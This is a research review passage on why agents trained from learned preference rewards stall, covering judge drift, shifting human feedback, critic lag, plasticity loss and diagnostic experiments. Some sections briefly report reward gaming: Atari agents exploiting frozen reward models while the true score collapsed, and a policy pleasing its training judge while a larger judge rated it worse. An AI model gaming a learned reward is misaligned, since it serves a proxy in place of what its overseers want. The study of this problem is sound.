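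In one run, a policy with four billion parameters trained with a judge of the same size that reasons before answering. The policy's Elo rating from the larger judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the smaller judge, on a separate scale, rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The fall means that the larger judge would prefer the step-320 policy's story to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

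The exact size of this fall is uncertain because it comes from a single run, the rating was 577 only ten steps before the end, and the peak is the highest of dozens of noisy measurements. Across eight pairings of policy and judge sizes, the average fall from peak to final rating was 130 points with judges that reason and 60 with judges that answer directly.

On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the larger judge more often than the direct judges did. Yet in seven of the eight pairings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak. As Raychev and colleagues note, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The larger judge also learned from stories written by people and may be unreliable on the policies' stories too, so we can't assume that human readers would see the same decline.

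### Feedback that changes while it continues

The nature of human feedback can change during training, even if the feedback never stops. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human and scripted answers on three tasks with a simulated walking robot. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent received ten rounds of 100 comparisons. The last round was at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000.

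The table gives the agents' scores divided by those of a baseline trained on the true reward. The first two columns come from agents trained for 20,000 steps after a single round of comparisons. The other two are averages over the period after the last round.

| Task | Human, after first round | Scripted, after first round | Human, after last round | Scripted, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
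| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human answers worked better than scripted ones at first and worse at the end. In between, while feedback continued, the results were almost the same. The early advantage may be partly because people often called a pair of clips a tie when both showed a robot flailing, but the script always picked a winner, even when the difference meant little.

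Both groups of agents stopped receiving comparisons at the same step. After that, the agents trained on scripted answers still averaged 96% of the baseline's score on standing and 91% on walking, so the end of feedback doesn't always cause a serious stall. These agents had 1,000 comparisons and REED's extra training task for the reward model, whereas QPA's walker agents had 100 comparisons and no such task.

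Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become worse at guiding the robot as its behaviour approaches the goal. However, people agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. They may have agreed on a goal that differed from the formula. In one example, a robot trained on human answers for the walking task ran instead.

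People may also judge the same action differently depending on what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog with rewards and punishments from −50 to 50. The dog walked badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts for different groups, then acceptably in the third attempt for everyone. People gave the first step of the third attempt an average of +9.8 if the dog had walked badly before, −18.3 if it had walked acceptably and −10.8 if it had walked well.

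MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the first, the second has an advantage of about 1 and earns praise, but once the agent almost always takes the third, the second has an advantage of about −1 and earns criticism. The praise helps a poor agent improve, but a reward model that stopped learning at that stage would keep rewarding the second action when it was no longer an improvement.

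Treating this feedback as a fixed reward can even undo what an agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER, an earlier method that works this way, to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball. They first gave the robot many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large value. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, TAMER lowered its estimate of what staying still was worth, and the robot drove off.

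Their own algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely. They proved that it converges to a local optimum if the feedback really is the advantage. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that COACH sometimes behaved suboptimally even with advantage feedback. It proposes a variant and proves that the variant converges with advantage feedback and two other kinds.

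Comparisons may be less prone to this problem than praise and punishment, because each clip provides a reference point for the other. QPA's scripted overseer always gives the same answer for the same two clips, so it avoids the problem, and QPA's stall must have another cause.

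## Agents that cannot follow a changing reward

An agent may also stall because it adapts poorly to a changing reward. On Quadruped-walk, new agents trained on REED's finished reward model did better than the agents that had trained alongside it. Those earlier agents' reward changed whenever the overseer answered more comparisons. Such changes may leave an agent with outdated estimates or with networks that have become worse at learning.

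### What a reward update does to the agent

Suppose a robot can shuffle or trot. After a new session of comparisons, the reward model's score for a trotting step rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The replay buffer still holds many trotting steps with a reward of 0.4, and the agent now adds new ones with a reward of 0.6. The critic would fit something in between for the same movement.

PEBBLE fixes this by relabelling the rewards in its buffer. The agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by storing no rewards and computing each one from the current reward model when it draws a step from the buffer.

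However, relabelling corrects only one part of the critic's target. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, the target is

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

The first term is now up to date, but the second comes from the critic, which still reflects the old reward. Suppose the robot commits to one gait for good, a shuffling step earns 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Shuffling is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. Trotting was worth 40 under the old reward and is worth 60 under the new one. The first new target for trotting is only $0.6 + 0.99 \times 40 = 40.2$. If the critic fits its targets perfectly each time it goes through the buffer, its estimate after $n$ passes is

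$$60 - 20 \times 0.99^n,$$

which takes 69 passes to exceed 50. Until then the critic rates shuffling higher, although the new reward favours trotting.

The policy follows the critic, so the robot keeps shuffling. It adds few trotting steps to the buffer, leaving the critic little data to correct its estimate. If the overseer compares only recent behaviour, most of the new comparisons also show shuffling.

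The 69 passes are only illustrative, since a real critic fits its targets imperfectly and what it learns about one state affects its estimates for others. The critic must also relearn its estimates when the reward's scale changes, even if the best behaviour stays the same, so Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a fixed spread.

This lag could hold an agent back while feedback continues. It is a weaker explanation for a stall that begins when feedback ends, because the reward model then stops changing and the critic has time to catch up. The lag would continue after that only if something else kept the critic from learning, such as a lack of data on the better behaviour or damage to the network. No published study appears to have measured the lag directly.

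### How much the learned reward shifts

Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the learned reward changes. For each transition in the replay buffer, they computed the variance of its predicted reward across updates of the reward model. They compared PEBBLE with and without REED's next-state prediction on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, over ten runs.

With few comparisons, REED's rewards changed less from one update to the next than the other method's, but with 500 or more the two methods differed little. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that steadier rewards partly explain why REED's agents do better.

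On Quadruped-walk, though, REED with 500 comparisons averaged 110% of the baseline's score, while plain PEBBLE averaged 56%. Their rewards were about equally stable by then, so stability can't explain most of that gap. The variance also doesn't show whether an update improved the reward, since a reward model that barely distinguished one movement from another would look very stable.

### Critics that overestimate

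Errors in the critic can also mislead the policy when the reward model has few comparisons to learn from. Training pushes the policy toward actions that the critic overrates, and these overestimates are then used in the critic's targets for earlier steps. With a learned reward, the critic's errors add to the reward model's.

In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much critics overestimate value on Cheetah-run. They averaged the critic's value estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the discounted true reward that the current policy collected. The estimates were 32% too high for SURF, an extension of PEBBLE, 25% too high for Meta-Reward-Net, and 7% too high for their own method, STAR.

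STAR makes two changes. The first softens the overseer's answers, so that the reward model aims for a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1 for the preferred segment. The best gap between the two segments' total rewards is then

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

or about 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Without this change, a larger gap always lowers the loss. The second change trains an additional, more cautious critic that uses only actions already in the replay buffer, and keeps the policy close to the actions this critic favours.

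Bai and colleagues removed each change in turn, with these results:

| Version | Cheetah-run, score | Window-open, success | Sweep-into, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without softened answers | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the constraint on the policy | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

On all three tasks, removing the policy constraint did more harm than removing the softened answers. Changing how the agent learns can therefore raise its score without more comparisons. But the constraint also keeps the agent near familiar behaviour, where the reward model may be more accurate, so a better critic may not explain all of the gain.

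The overestimation figures have a similar problem. The critic learns from the learned reward, but Bai and colleagues compare its estimates with a value based on the true reward. If the reward model scores everything 20% too high, a perfect critic would appear to overestimate by 20%. Measuring the policy's return under the learned reward too would separate the critic's error from the reward model's. In addition, overestimating every action by the same amount would not change the policy's choices.

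### Networks that lose the ability to learn

After long training on changing data, a neural network can become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this plasticity loss. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, define it by comparison with a fresh network. Both networks train on the same new task with the same optimiser, and the plasticity loss is

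$$\text{error of the old network} - \text{error of the fresh network}.$$

A positive value means that earlier training has made the old network worse at learning the task. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. The network may fail to fit the new training data, or it may fit that data but do poorly on new inputs.

Reinforcement learning creates the conditions for plasticity loss even in an unchanging environment, because the policy reaches new states as it improves and the critic's targets change as it learns. For a preference-trained agent, the reward changes too. Klein and colleagues link plasticity loss to growing weights, neurons that stop responding and internal features that no longer distinguish different states. It remains unclear which of these are causes and which are symptoms.

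Large targets may also cause plasticity loss. As an agent improves, it earns more reward and its Q-values rise. Fitting these larger values can produce large errors and make the network's weights grow rapidly. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found that target size alone could explain a significant fraction of earlier examples of plasticity loss in deep reinforcement learning.

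This gives no obvious reason for the preference-trained quadruped to be affected more than its baseline. PEBBLE's learned reward lies between −1 and 1, and the true reward on these tasks lies between 0 and 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, neither reward can push the Q-values far beyond 100, not counting the bonus for randomness.

As a network's weights grow, an update of a given size changes the network proportionally less, so the effective learning rate falls. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that keeping this rate from falling too far reduces plasticity loss, and that raising it again can restore many of the favourable conditions of early training.

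Researchers disagree about how much harm changing targets do. Klein and colleagues describe a study that found inactive neurons even in agents trained on a fixed dataset, which suggests that the targets are the cause. Other researchers argue that a network can adjust to new targets by changing only its last layer, while new inputs may require it to relearn its internal features. The dispute matters for preference-based training because a reward update changes the targets for every stored step but not the states.

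Plasticity loss may also be too mild to matter on simple tasks. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) says it may not limit performance in many of the relatively small environments that researchers use as benchmarks. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a severe case, in which an agent had to keep learning as the Atari game or its mode changed. That is a much larger change than a revised reward for the same robot.

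### Plasticity on the quadruped

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measured plasticity in SAC agents on Quadruped-run, one of the tasks where QPA stalled, as well as on Humanoid-walk and Walker-run. The agents trained on the environment's own reward for a million steps, with different amounts of random noise in their observations or actions.

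Bordne and Biedenkapp periodically added a random offset to each of the critic's predictions and trained the critic to fit the results. They defined plasticity as the share of the initial error that this training removed in a fixed number of steps. The test is about equally hard throughout the agent's training because the targets always start close to the critic's current predictions.

On Quadruped-run with noisy observations, most runs that never did better than random behaviour also showed a catastrophic loss of plasticity. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps while keeping the replay buffer improved results on the two harder tasks. Resetting didn't help on Walker-run, where noise left the networks more plastic on average.

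Plasticity fell most early in training, at least in the two hard tasks with heavy noise where Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked it over time. In the worst case, ordinary SAC on Quadruped-run, the Q-values also grew out of control. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider that instability a greater danger than gradual plasticity loss.

This timing doesn't fit QPA's stall very well, since QPA's agent made good progress early and slowed only after about 300,000 steps. The baseline used SAC on the same task and kept improving, so plasticity loss could explain the difference only if the changing reward did extra damage to QPA's networks.

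### New experience in a growing buffer

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, offer an explanation that fits the timing better. After $k$ episodes of equal length, the newest episode makes up $1/k$ of the replay buffer. Suppose the critic has already fitted the earlier $k-1$ episodes as well as it can. The gradient from those episodes is then zero, so if the targets haven't moved, the gradient on the whole buffer is

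$$\frac{1}{k} \times \text{the gradient on the newest episode}.$$

The signal from new experience therefore shrinks as the buffer grows. Wu and colleagues also identify a separate problem, in which the network loses some of its capacity to fit new targets, but their remedy addresses the shrinking gradient. It draws recent steps more often, giving each step the weight

$$w = \max\!\big(w_{\min},\,1 - \text{age}/T\big),$$

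where $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls and $w_{\min}$ keeps old steps in use. They call this sample weight decay.

Sample weight decay improved results by 13.7% to 30.1% across several algorithms and standard benchmarks. It also improved a gradient-based measure of plasticity, mainly in the middle and late stages of training. On Humanoid-run, the reverse scheme, which favoured old steps, weakened the gradients and did worse than uniform sampling.

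QPA's hybrid replay also favours recent experience, and QPA turns it off after the last comparison. By Wu and colleagues' reasoning, turning it off could alone slow the agent, even with a perfect reward model.

The end of feedback might weaken the gradient in another way. Each reward update with relabelling changes the targets for the whole buffer, which adds a gradient that doesn't shrink with $k$. This added gradient disappears once the reward stops changing. This is an inference from Wu and colleagues' formula. The added gradient also helps only if the new reward is better than the old one.

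Neither Bordne and Biedenkapp nor Wu and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards, and no published study appears to have measured plasticity in agents trained this way. Researchers could easily add this test by training a stalled agent's critic and a fresh critic on the same targets and comparing their errors.

### New agents on frozen rewards

Training a new agent on the finished reward model removes both the outdated estimates and any damage to the networks. Ibarz and colleagues tried this on nine Atari games in 2018. They froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, although the researchers had expected a finished reward model to make learning easier.

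In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found ways to earn a high learned reward while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found that this exploitation lasted only when the learned reward was frozen. An overseer who kept giving feedback could mark it down soon after it appeared.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied what makes a reward model fail with new agents. On HalfCheetah, they fitted reward models to 2,000 scripted comparisons, collected in 50 rounds. The original agent trained for either 1 million or 8 million steps in total. They repeated the process ten times for each training length, then trained five new SAC agents on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 new agents per training length.

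The larger budget produced better original agents but worse new ones. Both budgets used the same number of comparisons, so the difference came from the behaviour being compared. With 8 million steps, the original agent trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, compared with 20,000 for the smaller budget. In one example from the larger budget, nearly all the compared segments showed high-reward behaviour. In one from the smaller budget, the segments covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly.

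McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new agent. They didn't test this by adding comparisons of worse behaviour. In a small grid world, more training between rounds didn't harm the new agents, so the effect may depend on the task.

They also tested whether averaging several reward networks helps. This test used a different grid world, with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the comparisons rarely showed the outer one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

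A single network sometimes gave a very high reward to parts of the outer room, and a new agent could go there to collect it. Five networks rarely make the same mistake in the same place, so averaging their rewards lowers these false highs. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so the problem didn't show in their scores. McKinney and colleagues report this result only for the grid world, not for HalfCheetah.

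### Two tests for a stalled agent

To locate the cause of a stall, researchers could freeze the final reward model and train a new agent on it. Separately, they could take the stalled agent, replace its learned reward with the true one and continue training. The second test should relabel the whole replay buffer with the true reward and match the two rewards' scales. The outcomes would point to different causes:

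| New agent on the final learned reward | Stalled agent on the true reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the stall | Stays stuck | The agent's networks, policy or stored experience |
| Stalls at a similar level | Improves | The learned reward |
| Gets past the stall | Improves | The combination of this agent and this reward |
| Stalls at a similar level | Stays stuck | Problems in both, or a limit of the algorithm |

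If the new agent gets past the stall but the original stays stuck, resetting the original's networks while keeping its buffer would narrow down the cause. If the original then recovers, the likely cause is its old networks or the policy they had learned, and if it stays stuck, the likely cause is the stored experience.

If both agents improve, the learned reward may be flat or misleading only near the behaviour the original agent settled on. A new agent could reach better behaviour by another route, and the true reward would lead the original away from its plateau. If neither improves, the algorithm itself can still get past QPA's level on the quadruped tasks, since the true-reward baseline eventually scored higher than QPA there.

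A new agent's failure is harder to interpret than its success. McKinney and colleagues showed that a reward can work for an experienced agent but fail for a beginner, so a new agent's poor performance doesn't prove that the reward caused the original agent's stall. Interpreting a success also requires a fair comparison, because the new agent has the finished reward from its first step, while the original spent much of its training on unfinished versions. To make the comparison fairer, the original should keep training on the frozen reward for as long as the new agent trains.

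Switching to the true reward is itself a large reward update, so the critic needs time to adjust. A brief drop in performance wouldn't show that the agent had lost the ability to learn. Comparing the agent with a copy that continues on the learned reward would separate how much of any later improvement came from the switch and how much from extra training.

Researchers have run the first test with REED's rewards, on HalfCheetah and on Atari games. The results were mixed, and none of these experiments was designed to explain a stall after feedback ended. No published study appears to have switched a stalled agent to the true reward, and Hu and colleagues report neither test for QPA.
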